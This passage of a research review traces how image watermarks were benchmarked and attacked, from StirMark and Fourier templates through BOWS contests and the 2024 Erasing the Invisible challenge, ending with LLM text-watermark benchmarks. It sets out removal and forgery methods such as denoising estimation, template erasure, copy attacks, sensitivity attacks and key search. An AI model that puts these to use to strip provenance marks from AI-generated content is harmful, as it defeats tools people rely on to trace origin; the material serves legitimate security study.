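One alternative is to put the mark where rotation and resizing do little harm. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Moving the picture sideways changes the positions of the waves but not their strengths. Rotating the picture rotates the map of strengths, and enlarging the picture shrinks the map. If a designer describes each point on the map by its angle θ and the logarithm of its distance r from the centre, rotation by an angle α and enlargement by a factor s become simple shifts:

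(θ, log r) → (θ + α, log r − log s)

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Watermarking for Images*, based a watermark on this kind of resampling. According to Dugelay and colleagues, resampling introduces errors and leaves less room for the mark, which makes the mark less resistant to blurring and compression.

These maps recover only rotation and scale. To handle shearing and other linear distortions, Pereira and Pun's *Robust template matching for affine resistant image watermarks* (2000) adds a second signal, called a template, which carries no message and only reveals how the picture has been transformed. The template consists of peaks in the Fourier map along two lines through the centre, at angles and distances that the key determines. If a matrix T moves the points of the picture, the inverse transpose of T moves the points of the map. Whatever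 T is, a line through the centre remains a line through the centre, and all distances along it change by the same factor.

The detector lists the peaks in the map, sorts them by angle, and looks in each direction for distances that match the template's when scaled by some factor. After matching both lines, it chooses the matrix that fits the peaks with the smallest squared error, allows for the distortion, and reads the mark. Pereira and Pun report that the method did very well on StirMark's tests, which they ran on three pictures.

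Other designers repeated the mark in tiles across the picture. This repetition also produces regularly spaced peaks in the Fourier map. Rotating the picture rotates the grid of peaks, and shearing the picture slants it, so the detector can work out the distortion from the grid.

All these methods assume that one rule describes the movement of the whole picture. Six numbers can describe any combination of rotation, scaling, shearing, shifting and change of aspect ratio. In *Attack modelling*, Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001) regarded distortions of this kind as "more or less a solved issue". StirMark's random bending remained an open problem for almost every technique, because no single set of six numbers describes it.

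A detector could estimate a separate movement for each small area, but it would have much less signal in each one. If the mark is one tenth as strong as the picture, as in the earlier example, a correctly aligned detector finds an average about 51 standard deviations from zero over 512 × 512 pixels, but only about 3.2 over a block of 32 × 32. If the block may have moved by up to 10 pixels in each direction, the detector has 441 alignments to try, and in roughly one block in four at least one wrong alignment would reach 3.2 by chance.

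In August 2001, the Geneva researchers and two colleagues from Erlangen-Nuremberg wrote in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira, Pun and colleagues, 2001) that random bending still defeated most commercial tools, but that some recent methods could resist it. A few years later, Dugelay and colleagues mixed known reference bits with the message and used them to estimate small local movements.

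### The alignment signal as a target

A template has to stand out for the detector to find it after compression. Pereira and Pun found that a good strength for each peak was the local average of the Fourier map plus two standard deviations. But an attacker can also search for points that stand out, without a key.

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues turned this into an attack. They first estimate the watermark by treating it as noise in the picture, and look for peaks in the Fourier map of the estimate. They then replace each peak in the marked picture's Fourier map with a value interpolated from its neighbours, and rotate the picture slightly. The attack needs both steps, because a detector can correct a small rotation if it still has the template, and it doesn't need the template if the picture has not moved.

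They demonstrated the attack on a picture marked with the Digimarc software in Photoshop, and the software could not find the mark afterwards. Removing the peaks also raised the PSNR from 34.9 to 39.2 decibels, so the attack repaired some of the damage done by marking. An earlier Digimarc product had scored 16 out of 20 for rotation with cropping in Petitcolas and Anderson's 1998 tests. That score was accurate for a picture that had only been rotated, but it did not show whether the detector might depend on a signal that an attacker could erase first.

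Repeating marks did better. The Geneva group's own repeating mark survived the attack in 50 images of different sizes, and trying to remove all its peaks did more damage to the picture. But repetition also lets an attacker who finds the tile size from the peaks estimate the mark separately in each tile and average the results. With 16 tiles, averaging cuts the random error in the estimate to a quarter. A patent from the Geneva researchers, *Method for the estimation and recovering of general affine transform*, suggests distorting a repeating mark according to a secret key before embedding it, to defeat block-by-block removal.

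### Estimating the mark without the key

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues based several attacks, including template removal, on the same idea. If the marked picture is y = x + w, where x is the original and w the mark, a program that removes noise from photographs will also remove some of w. The difference between the program's input and output is an estimate of the mark.

StirMark already included averaging and median filters, which remove noise without any statistical model of the picture. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues used such a model. In one version, the estimate at each pixel is

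ŵ = [σ<sub>w</sub>² / (σ<sub>w</sub>² + σ<sub>x</sub>²)] × (y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the local average of the marked picture, σ<sub>w</sub>² the variance of the mark and σ<sub>x</sub>² the local variance of the original. Suppose the mark's variance is 9. In a smooth sky with a variance of 1, the program attributes 90% of each pixel's deviation from its surroundings to the mark. In foliage with a variance of 900, it attributes only 1%. The attacker can therefore recover the mark quite well in smooth areas and hardly at all in busy ones.

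An attacker who has an estimate of the mark can subtract g times that estimate from the picture, which reduces the detector's correlation by g times the part of the mark that the estimate captured. If the estimate captured half the mark, g = 2 brings the correlation to zero. Langelaar and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 1998, using a median filter and a factor of 2, but reported that it worked well only on marks made of fine detail.

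Subtracting too much would leave a negative copy of the mark, which a detector could easily read by reversing the signs. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues therefore change only some of the pixels, chosen at random, in the direction opposite to the estimated mark. They smooth the flat areas, where smoothing is hard to see, and make larger changes along edges and in textures, where noise is less noticeable. They call this perceptual remodulation.

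They tried it on three kinds of watermark and 15 small greyscale pictures, and published the results for one picture, a portrait of a girl. The watermarking programs found no mark in any of the three versions, and between 60% and 80% of the message bits were wrong. The PSNR rose slightly for one mark and fell by about 1 and 2 decibels for the other two. Random guessing gets half the bits wrong, so the higher error rates suggest that the attack sometimes overshot. If 80% of the bits are wrong, flipping every bit leaves only 20% wrong.

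A designer can make the mark harder to estimate by giving it the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* describes an idealised case in which the mark's power at every frequency is a fixed fraction of the picture's. The best linear estimate of the mark is then a faint copy of the marked picture y, ŵ = ay, with the same a at every frequency. Subtracting g times this estimate leaves (1 − ga)y, the marked picture at lower contrast. The correlation reaches zero only when ga = 1, which also erases the picture.

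Real pictures fit the model less neatly, and an attacker can also add noise. When the researchers analysed the contest as a game, the best mark depended on how much damage the attacker could do. A mark spread evenly over all frequencies was close to the best against weak attacks, but one matched to the picture was more suitable against strong ones. A ranking of watermarks at one strength of attack may therefore not hold at another.

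An attacker can also use the estimate to forge a mark. In the copy attack, which Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel published in 2000, the attacker estimates the mark in one picture, adjusts its strength to suit a second picture and adds it there. The detector may then report the owner's mark in a picture that the owner never marked. The attacker needs neither the key nor the details of the algorithm, though the method works mainly on marks that a program simply adds to the picture. StirMark 3.1 did not test for forgery. It modified marked pictures to test whether the mark survived, so a detector that found a mark in every picture would have passed.

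### The second-generation benchmark

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues combined these attacks into a benchmark with six categories, each worth one point. They tested two commercial programs, A and B, and their own scheme, C, on five pictures.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, three methods | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Denoising, then perceptual remodulation | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Denoising, then StirMark's random bending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
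| Copy attack (1 = forgery failed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Template removal, then a small rotation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wavelet compression | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Total out of 6 | 0.79 | 1.75 | 3.52 |

The most important result, in the first row, is that neither commercial mark survived any of 15 attempts at denoising, an attack that needs no knowledge of the key. B's higher total comes entirely from the copy attack. On the five removal tests, B scored 0.75 and A scored 0.79.

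The two rows in which every scheme scored zero are less informative. Random bending alone defeated nearly every mark, so denoising the picture first could hardly lower the score. C's zero for template removal may also have little to do with templates. Pereira, Voloshynovskiy and Pun (2000), in *Effective channel coding for DCT watermarks*, designed C only for attacks that leave the picture's geometry unchanged, and were still working on resistance to geometric changes. If C had no template when they tested it, the rotation in the template-removal test would have been enough to defeat it. On the other four tests, C scored 3.52 out of 4.

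Voloshynovskiy and colleagues conclude that several algorithms do well on StirMark, while almost all those they evaluated do badly on the new tests. They evaluated only three algorithms and give no StirMark scores for them, so the contrast depends on results from elsewhere, such as those for Digimarc's software. That software scored 20 out of 20 for filtering in 1998, but Voloshynovskiy and colleagues mention a 1999 attack by Holliman and colleagues that removed Digimarc marks by predicting each pixel from its neighbours. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two results may come from different versions of the software. It still suggests a gap in StirMark's coverage, since a perfect score against its filters did not mean that a mark would survive a method designed to estimate it.

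StirMark's scoring also gave such attacks little weight. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* calls it an excellent tool, but one heavily weighted towards geometric changes. The paper lists nine categories, seven of which move or remove pixels. A mark that resisted all seven except random bending would get two thirds of the total score, even if every filter and compression setting in the other two categories destroyed it. A good template could provide much of that resistance, and an attacker could remove this protection by erasing the template.

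### Measuring visible damage

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues in Geneva also proposed replacing PSNR with a measure, developed by Andrew Watson, that accounts for texture. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, breaks each block into components from coarse to fine, and divides the error in each component by the smallest error a person would notice there.

That smallest visible error, m, depends on brightness and on how strong the component already is. If t is the threshold without any texture and c the strength of the component, then

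m = max(t, |c|<sup>0.7</sup> t<sup>0.3</sup>)

for every component except the block's average brightness. With t = 1 and c = 100, m is about 25, so strong texture can hide an error 25 times as large.

To compare the two measures, the researchers added the same noise to a photograph of a car and one of a mandrill, whose fur hides noise well. The PSNR was 31.7 decibels for both. Watson's measure gave an error of 9.07 for the car and 4.15 for the mandrill, which matches how visible the noise is in each. The researchers set an overall error limit of 4.1 for a good picture. They also set a limit for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, because obvious damage to a small area can have little effect on an average. A portrait with somebody's initials written on it had an overall error of only 0.26, but failed because two blocks exceeded the local limit.

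They also proposed a simpler PSNR that gives more weight to errors in smooth areas, and wrote that it ranked three marked versions of another picture correctly, but their printed figures do not support this. The version with the most visible mark has the highest value, 29.3 decibels against 26.4 and 27.9, although a higher value should mean better quality.

Watson's measure makes the benchmark results more convincing because it shows that stronger embedding does not explain C's lead. On four of the five pictures, A's mark produced errors between 2.6 and 3.7 and C's between 0.3 and 0.6, so C's mark was much less visible even though it was more robust. The fifth picture, of a bear, had visible marks from all three programs and should have failed the quality check, but it still counted towards the averages.

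The researchers applied Watson's measure to the marked pictures before the attacks. They judged the attacked pictures by PSNR and by eye. Watson's measure would not have solved the problem with geometric attacks either, because it also compares the two pictures position by position.

### Checkmark, Optimark and Certimark

The Geneva tests became part of Checkmark, a free program that members of the group presented in *Second generation benchmarking and application oriented evaluation* (Pereira and colleagues, 2001). Checkmark grouped its tests by application. In *Attacks, applications and evaluation of known watermarking algorithms with Checkmark*, Meerwald and Pereira (2002) added groups for medical images, logos and video frames, including frames slanted by filming a cinema screen. They also compared ten published algorithms on a group of tests without geometric changes. They called this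 restriction artificial but defended it because an interesting method could otherwise score badly just for lacking a way to realign the picture.

A mark that did well in that group might therefore fail after a slight rotation. The group is useful for comparing ways of hiding a signal, but a buyer would also need the results of the other tests. Optimark, another benchmark of the period, concentrated on detection statistics and could plot the trade-off between missed marks and false alarms.

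The European project Certimark, which began in May 2000 with 15 academic and industrial partners, was more ambitious. It planned to publish a benchmark, make it a reference for buyers and sellers, and certify the watermarks that passed. According to *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, the project would develop its evaluation tools at the same time as the watermarks it meant to certify. Designers could then have learned the tests while still working on their watermarks, and might have overfitted to those tests unless the certifier withheld some.

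The second-generation benchmark raises a similar difficulty, since the highest score went to C, a scheme by the people who wrote the tests. They acknowledge that their attacks target marks that are added to the picture, and C was not of that kind. They argue that good denoising attacks on other kinds of mark are much harder to develop. That may well be true, but C's lead could shrink once somebody developed one.

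### Did designers tune their marks to StirMark?

The clearest evidence comes from C. JPEG compression divides each component of an image block by a number from a table and rounds the result, so weak components become zero. Pereira and colleagues worked out how strong each component must be to survive compression at a quality of 10. Their program hides a 1 by raising a component towards that level and a 0 by lowering it towards zero. It uses only components with a survival level below 70, because the others would need too much change. The new scheme survived compression down to a quality of 10, compared with 30 for an earlier version.

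Voloshynovskiy and colleagues later explained that this setting was the worst case in StirMark's compression tests, so the Geneva designers had built a setting from the test into the watermark.

Whether this was overfitting depends on how C did elsewhere. Its success against denoising shows that it had not become useless outside JPEG, but its results against wavelet compression were weaker. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues compressed each picture at 15 rates. The seven from 7 bits per pixel down to 1 made up 75% of the score, and the eight from 0.9 down to 0.2 made up the rest. If C passed every test in the first group, its score of 0.79 means it passed only six or seven of the 40 tests in the second. It probably never survived the lowest rate, which the researchers consider roughly equal to a JPEG quality of 10.

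C therefore seems to have withstood severe compression in the format it was built for and failed at a similar level in another. A had the same wavelet score without any known tuning to JPEG. These results are consistent with overfitting, but the two experiments used pictures of different sizes. Nobody published wavelet results for the untuned version of C, so we can't tell whether the tuning improved its resistance to JPEG more than its resistance to compression in general. Pereira and colleagues said that they had optimised the method for JPEG and were extending it to wavelets.

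Templates are weaker evidence that watermarks were built to pass StirMark. Pereira and Pun tested theirs with StirMark, and shearing had been a known weakness of the Geneva group's earlier mark. But their detector solves for any linear distortion, so it should handle a rotation of 1.5 degrees as well as the rotations on StirMark's list. The benchmark exposed a weakness and the designers fixed the general problem, as its creators had hoped. Dugelay and colleagues named StirMark's random bending as a particular target, but their scheme came too late to explain the scores of 2001.

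Voloshynovskiy and colleagues called StirMark's attacks outdated because many watermarking technologies already had built-in defences against them. They did not name the technologies or say how they knew. Petitcolas had encouraged designers to use the tests early in development to find weak points. This is sensible advice, but a designer who follows it can no longer treat the same tests as held-out evidence.

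These sources show that one design choice was deliberately based on a StirMark setting, and they suggest that such choices were common. They do not show how much tuning contributed to the typical score. A gap in StirMark's coverage could by itself explain why the commercial programs failed against denoising and template removal, whether or not their designers had ever run StirMark.

### A minimum that users could extend

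The StirMark tests had been offered as a minimum, and Petitcolas had conceded that such tests could settle only the first levels of robustness, which answered much of this criticism. The Geneva group did not dispute the value of the older tests and presented its benchmark as a complement to them.

On this view, the people at fault were those who took a good score as proof of security. But StirMark's averaged score made that mistake easier, because a watermark could fail one test completely and still score well.

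On his website, *The information hiding homepage*, Petitcolas also invited users to write their own attacks for the rewritten StirMark and offered to include them in the main program. This could close a gap in coverage only after someone had devised the missing attack and someone had added it. In 1998, Langelaar and colleagues had published a way to estimate a watermark and subtract it. But when Voloshynovskiy and colleagues revised their paper in October 2000, they still described StirMark's attacks as taking no account of the statistics of pictures or watermarks.

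## What did public contests reveal that the suites did not?

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry consortium, invited the public to defeat its audio watermarks. In Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail*, a member of one team recalls that the team relied on comparing a marked file with the same file unmarked to find where the mark was, and on using the detector to learn whether a given file still had a mark. Once attackers know where a mark sits in one file, they can usually remove it from others.

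StirMark 3.1 used neither source. Later image contests let attackers query a detector and recorded how much each attack damaged the image, so their results can be compared with those of the suites.

### Finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers

A greyscale picture of 512 × 512 pixels can be treated as a point in a space with 262,144 dimensions, one for each pixel. The detector divides this space into a region where it reports a mark and a region where it doesn't. A marked picture lies inside the first region, and the least damaging way to remove the mark is to move the picture to the nearest point outside.

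From one detector answer, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary a picture is on. But if two pictures are on opposite sides, the boundary must cross the line between them. The attacker submits the picture halfway along, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten answers narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original distance.

This gives the distance to the boundary in one direction, which is probably not the shortest. The attacker then changes the direction slightly, at a single pixel, and measures again to see whether the boundary is closer. After doing this for every pixel, the attacker knows which way the boundary slopes and can head for its nearest point. Researchers call this a sensitivity attack.

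The earlier example of a mark with a strength of 1 spread over 10,000 values shows how much an attacker gains by subtracting the keyed sequence instead of adding random noise. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector's average has to fall by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the keyed sequence achieves this, with a PSNR of about 53 decibels between the marked and attacked pictures. Random noise mostly cancels out in the detector's average, so it would need a strength of about 60 grey levels to have the same effect. That would lower the PSNR to about 13 decibels and ruin the picture.

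No fixed list of image operations can contain this attack, because the change depends on the detector's outputs and therefore on the key. A tester could save the final change and add it to a list, but against a mark made with another key it would typically move the average by 0.006 instead of 0.6. A benchmark would need access to the detector to run this kind of attack, which Kutter and Petitcolas had already listed.

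### The first BOWS contest

ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers, opened the Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS) on 15 December 2005. Contestants downloaded three marked greyscale pictures, Strawberry, Wood Path and Church, and tried to remove the marks without knowing the algorithm. They uploaded their altered copies to a website, which reported whether the detector still found the mark and how far the copy differed from the marked picture. An attack counted only if the altered copy's PSNR was at least 30 decibels, which allows a typical error of about 8 grey levels. Contestants who succeeded on all three pictures were ranked by average PSNR.

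The organisers, Barni and Piva, describe the results in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007). At first they allowed 30 uploads a day, and contestants removed the mark only from the Strawberry image. They then raised the limit to 5,000 so contestants could try sensitivity attacks. After three months they published the name of the algorithm, a 2004 design by Miller, Doërr and Cox, and kept the contest open for three more months.

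| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | secret | published |
| Internet addresses | over 300 | over 100 |
| Uploads | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Successful uploads | 10,034 (13.9%) | 20,666 (2.9%) |
| Participants who succeeded on all three pictures | 10 | 17 |
| Best average PSNR | 39.22 dB | 58.07 dB |

The best result of the first phase had a typical error of nearly 3 grey levels. At 58.07 decibels, the damage is about the same as changing one pixel in ten by one grey level.

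Scott Craver's team from Binghamton University won the first phase. In *How we broke the BOWS watermark*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) explain that they worked out the watermark's design before seriously attacking it. They damaged the pictures as badly as they could while the detector still found a mark, and so learned which parts of the picture the detector did not use. This led them to the frequencies that held the mark and to a flaw that made the detector sensitive to isolated spikes of noise. They could then remove the mark by amplifying a few frequency components.

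Craver's team coined "superrobustness" for a mark's ability to survive some kinds of damage far better than anyone would reasonably expect. They considered it a security weakness because it helps an attacker learn how the detector works. In a suite such as StirMark, the same survival would count in the mark's favour.

### Did knowing the algorithm help?

The best PSNR rose by almost 19 decibels after the organisers published the algorithm, but nearly all of the improvement came from one person, Andreas Westfeld of the Technical University of Dresden. The next best result in the second phase was 36.76 decibels, lower than Craver's in the first. The other results were between 30.11 and 31.53, barely above the minimum. If knowledge of the algorithm had been the main cause, other contestants should have improved too.

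Westfeld used a sensitivity attack and uploaded so many pictures that the organisers imposed a new limit of 3,000 a day. Average uploads per address rose from about 240 in the first phase to about 7,200 in the second. The share of successful uploads fell, as expected when most uploads are measurements and few are finished attacks. Westfeld said knowing the algorithm had mainly saved time.

*Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) reports similar quality from a sensitivity attack that used no knowledge of the algorithm. After one round of the attack, the three pictures had PSNRs of 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 decibels. The two University of Vigo researchers did not compete, because one of them was on the contest's steering committee. They ran the detector on their own computers, with no limit on the number of queries.

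An attacker can also stop early. The Vigo researchers exceeded 40 decibels on all three pictures after measuring only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels. They also describe a version by John Earl that took account of what people notice in a picture and reached between 35 and 38 decibels with a little over 1,500 queries. The original limit of 30 queries a day would have stretched that attack over about 50 days but not prevented it.

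Barni and Piva thought that knowing the algorithm certainly helped, but mainly by saving effort, since a blind attack on one picture could take weeks. They expected little gain in picture quality. The two phases were not a clean comparison, because different people took part in each, and one team had used what Comesaña and Pérez-González call social engineering to learn the algorithm while it was still officially secret. That team also found a previously published version of the third picture and used it to remove the mark at 37.35 decibels.

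Knowing the algorithm mattered far more to anyone who wanted the key. The Vigo researchers found a public version of the watermarking program and guessed that the organisers had marked all three pictures with the same key and message. They tried one key after another until the program read the same message in each picture. After nine days on a shared computer, they had the key (7168) and the message ("BOWS*"). They then replaced the message with "BOWS+" and blended the result with the marked picture until the detector stopped finding the original message. The final pictures had PSNRs between 53.5 and 56.9 decibels.

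The pictures from the key-search attack were sturdier than those from the blind attack. When a reviewer copied the blindly attacked pictures out of the electronic version of the paper, the detector found the mark in them again. The researchers confirmed this for two of the three. They suspected that copying had slightly blurred the pictures, which would weaken the attacker's changes more than the watermark, and a smoothing filter brought the mark back in all three. An attack that aims for the highest possible PSNR leaves the picture just outside the detection boundary, so ordinary processing may make the mark detectable again. The key-search pictures did not have this problem, so an attacker who expects a website to recompress the picture might do better with a lower PSNR.

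### Counting what an attacker needs to see

Westfeld would have had to start again for a fourth picture. With the key, the Vigo researchers could have removed the mark from any number of pictures that used the same key, or added forged marks to new ones, with almost no extra work.

Kalker's 2001 definitions separate these two achievements. Kalker treats a watermark as a hidden communication channel, which is robust if its capacity declines smoothly as the content degrades, and secure if unauthorised people can't access it. Cayre and colleagues interpret access as removing, reading or writing the hidden message.

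Their security level, the number of marked items needed to estimate the key, can be worked out roughly for spread-spectrum marks using only averages. Suppose n pictures all contain the same keyed sequence at strength δ. If an attacker averages them, the mark keeps its strength, but the pictures differ from each other, so their own values shrink to about σ/√n. The two are equally strong when

n = σ² / δ²

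In the running example, where σ is 10 and δ is 1, this takes 100 pictures. An attacker who then takes the sign of each averaged value will get about 84% of the key's signs right, or about 98% with 400 pictures. If the mark carries several bits, each with its own sequence, the sequences share the mark's strength and the number of pictures needed rises in proportion to the number of bits, so a 64-bit mark would need about 6,400.

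A robustness score can be misleading about security. Doubling a mark's strength helps it survive noise and compression, but by the same formula, the attacker then needs only a quarter as many pictures. However, Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, later measured security by the chance of guessing any key that works as well as the real one, and found no conflict between this kind of security and robustness in the two correlation-based schemes they studied.

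Security also depends on what the attacker sees. Cayre and colleagues consider a simple scheme that writes message bits into secret positions in the content. If the messages are random and the attacker sees only marked items, no number of items reveals the positions. But if the attacker also knows the messages, they can use each item to rule out about half of the remaining wrong positions for a given bit, so about nine items are enough to find the right one among 512. An attacker who has the original items instead of the messages soon learns which positions carry the message but not their order, so they can erase the message but not read it.

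### BOWS-2 and a modern comparison

Furon and Bas designed a new watermark, *Broken Arrows* (2008), for a second contest, BOWS-2. The contest ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. They made the shape of the watermark's detection region partly random to hinder attackers. Before the contest, they tested the watermark on 2,000 images with standard image processing, and the results seemed promising to them.

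The organisers varied the attackers' access between episodes. In the first, each internet address could query the detector 30 times a day. They removed this limit in the second to allow sensitivity attacks. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) points out that a well-chosen query can reveal up to one bit of information about the watermark. At 30 queries a day, collecting the 10,000 or so answers needed for the earlier spread-spectrum example would take most of a year.

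Xie, who later worked on improving Broken Arrows, writes that the contest's first episode had shown the watermark to be very robust. Its security flaws appeared in the second and third episodes, when attackers could study many pictures marked with the same key. Good results in the first episode and on the 2,000 test images did not predict how well the watermark would resist attackers with more information.

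Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, compared Broken Arrows with two recent watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, which use neural networks to embed and read the mark. They marked 200 photographs at the same PSNR and set each detector to give one false alarm in a million. The only ordinary edit they tried that could defeat a detector was JPEG compression at a quality of 5. Even when using image generators to redraw the picture, an attacker without feedback had to reduce the PSNR to 30 decibels or less to erase any of the three marks.

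The differences became much larger when the attacker could query the detector. With 2,000 yes-or-no answers per picture, the attack did far less damage to pictures marked by the neural methods, a gap of nearly 15 decibels in PSNR. When Gesny and Giboulot gave the attacker full access to the neural detectors, it could erase their marks at a PSNR of about 60 decibels. Erasing the Broken Arrows mark lowered the PSNR to about 40 decibels, which means pixel changes roughly ten times as large, even though the attacker also had the key.

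Gesny and Giboulot attribute this partly to weaknesses that neural networks share and partly to the lack of a key. The neural detectors have no secret apart from the program itself, so anyone who obtains the program can remove or copy the marks. The comparison favours the older method in some respects, because it leaves out rotation, cropping and other geometric changes, which the newer methods usually handle, and tests only whether a mark is present, although the newer methods were built to carry long messages. One of the redrawing attacks, however, did more harm to Broken Arrows. Gesny and Giboulot have published other work with Furon, one of its designers, so a replication by another group would be useful.

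### Erasing the Invisible

The largest recent contest was Erasing the Invisible, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It had two tracks with 300 marked images each. In the "beige-box" track, contestants knew which watermarking method the organisers had used but not its settings, and in the "black-box" track they knew neither. The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams (Ding, An, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025, *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*). Averaged over both tracks, the five best teams removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while keeping their quality high.

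A team led from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi won both tracks. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report that detectors set to a false-positive rate of 0.1% still found marks in 4.3% of the team's black-box images and 3.7% of its beige-box images, or about 13 and 11 images out of 300.

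The contest allowed five submissions a day in each track, or about 265 over the whole submission period, and each returned scores for the full set of images. Under these limits the team could not have mapped the detection boundary as Westfeld did, so it instead fitted its attack to each kind of watermark.

Half of the beige-box images carried a version of StegaStamp, a neural watermark. The team made 1,000 images and used a public copy of StegaStamp to mark each one twice, once with a random message and once with every bit of that message flipped. They then trained a model to turn the first version into the second, which took less than two hours on one graphics processor. When the team used this model alone, the watermark remained detectable in only 2.3% of the beige-box images, but their colour and contrast suffered. The team improved its overall score by accepting a slightly higher detection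 rate in return for better image quality.

The other half carried a version of TreeRing, which hides rings in the frequencies of the random noise that an image generator starts from. To defeat it, the team only had to shift the picture 7 pixels sideways and fill the gap at the edge with the original columns. This resembles the alignment attacks of 1997, and any suite could include it. Its success suggests a gap in coverage that suites could close by adding more attacks, whereas the attack on StegaStamp had to be trained on examples of that watermark.

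In the black-box track, the team inspected the pictures and their frequency maps by eye. Some pictures had marks along their borders, some had circles or squares in their frequency maps, and others showed nothing unusual. The team used these differences to sort the images into four groups, then redrew them with an image generator, using different settings for each group. TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* reports that all the winners tailored their attacks in some way. Most of the contest's eight watermarking pipelines, which ranged from basic to advanced, failed against the best teams.

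According to its website, the 2024 contest Erasing the Invisible was inspired by WAVES, a fixed benchmark for image watermarks. Human judges chose the winners so that teams could not win by exploiting the automatic quality measures. The winning team took its copy of the StegaStamp watermark from the public WAVES software, so the benchmark's openness made it easier to develop an attack that the benchmark did not include.

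New attacks continue to appear. In 2026, three members of the winning team published *RAVEN*, which removes watermarks by generating the same scene from a new viewpoint. Ding and colleagues have released the contest's images, evaluation software and results, so other researchers can repeat the test. But designers can also tune new watermarks to it, as they could with StirMark.

### How far can a contest be trusted?

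Comesaña and Pérez-González argue that contests expose weaknesses, test theoretical attacks under practical conditions, and draw on the ideas of many independent attackers. But the result depends heavily on who takes part and how hard they try. Without one BOWS entrant, Westfeld, the best average PSNR would have fallen from 39.22 to 36.76 decibels after the organisers published the algorithm, which would have suggested that publication made the mark harder to remove. In the first phase, most successful attacks arrived in the last three or four days, so an earlier deadline would have made the watermark look much stronger.

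The best attack in a contest, like the worst result on a suite, gives only an upper bound on a watermark's robustness, because a more persistent attacker might do better. The number of participants who fail to remove the watermark is even less informative. Barni and Piva concluded that the watermark was highly robust because so few participants removed it from all three pictures, but they also report that many gave up after a few attempts.

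BOWS tested one watermark on three pictures, so it could not show which of two designs was stronger or how results varied across different kinds of image. Its quality rule also excluded some of the attacks that StirMark was best at. People may hardly notice a small rotation, but when Westfeld removed all three marks by rotating the pictures, the PSNRs were between 22.9 and 28.9 decibels, below the minimum of 30. The later contests used more images, and the one in 2024 used several watermarks, but neither could ensure that contestants spent equal effort on each target.

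At a workshop in Geneva in September 2006, three months after BOWS ended, Teddy Furon gave a talk titled "Is benchmarking just an academic chimera?", and people from universities and industry debated the value of benchmarks afterwards. According to the preface to ECRYPT's proceedings, they concluded that benchmarking is useful if, and only if, non-experts can understand the results. A product designer who knows little about watermarking should be able to use them to choose an algorithm for a well-defined application.

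A clear result, such as StirMark's score out of 20, is not enough for a product designer, who also needs to know what access the test gave the attacker and whether real attackers would have the same. According to the Freedom to Tinker post, watermarks are strongest when every copy of a file carries the same mark and the public has no detector. They are considerably weaker when consumer devices check for the mark, because anyone who buys a device can query its detector.

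## What do benchmarks for text watermarks test?

The first benchmarks for LLM watermarks appeared in late 2023, less than a year after the green-list method. Like Kutter and Petitcolas, their designers had to account for the trade-off between a watermark's strength and the damage it does.

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares the quality of texts marked by four watermarks at the same detection rate. It adjusts each watermark until its detector finds about 95% of marked texts, averaged over nine tasks, and then repeats the test at 70%. All four are green-list designs: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' ordinary and strict versions, Zhao and colleagues' fixed list, and V2, a later version that draws its lists differently.

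V2 did best overall on the model Llama 2 7B, but its task scores were still 60% lower than the unmarked model's at 95% detection and 31% lower at 70%. The fixed list did worst, with scores 68% and 49% lower at the same detection rates. But when set for 70% detection, the fixed list had a higher quality score (14.5) than V2 set for 95% (11.2), so a tester who ignored the detection rates could have wrongly ranked the fixed list above V2.

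Short answers help to explain these heavy losses. In four of the nine tasks, the expected answer averages fewer than ten words. If all T tokens of a text are green, its score is

z = √(T(1 − γ)/γ)

Reaching a threshold of 4 takes 48 tokens when the green list holds three quarters of the vocabulary, 16 when it holds half, and only 2 when it holds a tenth. To get 95% detection, Tu and colleagues set the ordinary watermark's green list to a tenth of the vocabulary and added 10 to every green logit, which nearly forces the model to use that tenth. In the 70% test, three of the watermarks had green lists holding three quarters of the vocabulary, and their detectors found no marks in the short factual answers.

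The z-test is also unreliable for such short answers. If the green list holds one tenth of the vocabulary, both tokens of an unmarked two-token answer will be green once in 100 times, which is enough to pass a threshold of 4. For long texts, that threshold implies a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. The detector for the ordinary watermark did wrongly flag about 1% of the reference answers to factual questions.

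Tu and colleagues describe the detection rate as a measure of robustness to disturbance, but the only disturbance is the change of task and length. They do not edit the marked text before running the detector.

### Scoring a watermark by its best attacks

Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) did include attacks in *Mark My Words*. They also objected to WaterBench's settings, arguing that a mark detectable in fewer than 10 tokens must badly damage the text. They instead ran more than 1,200 combinations of watermark and settings, selected those that lowered quality by at most 1%, and compared how many tokens each detector needed at a false-positive rate of 2%.

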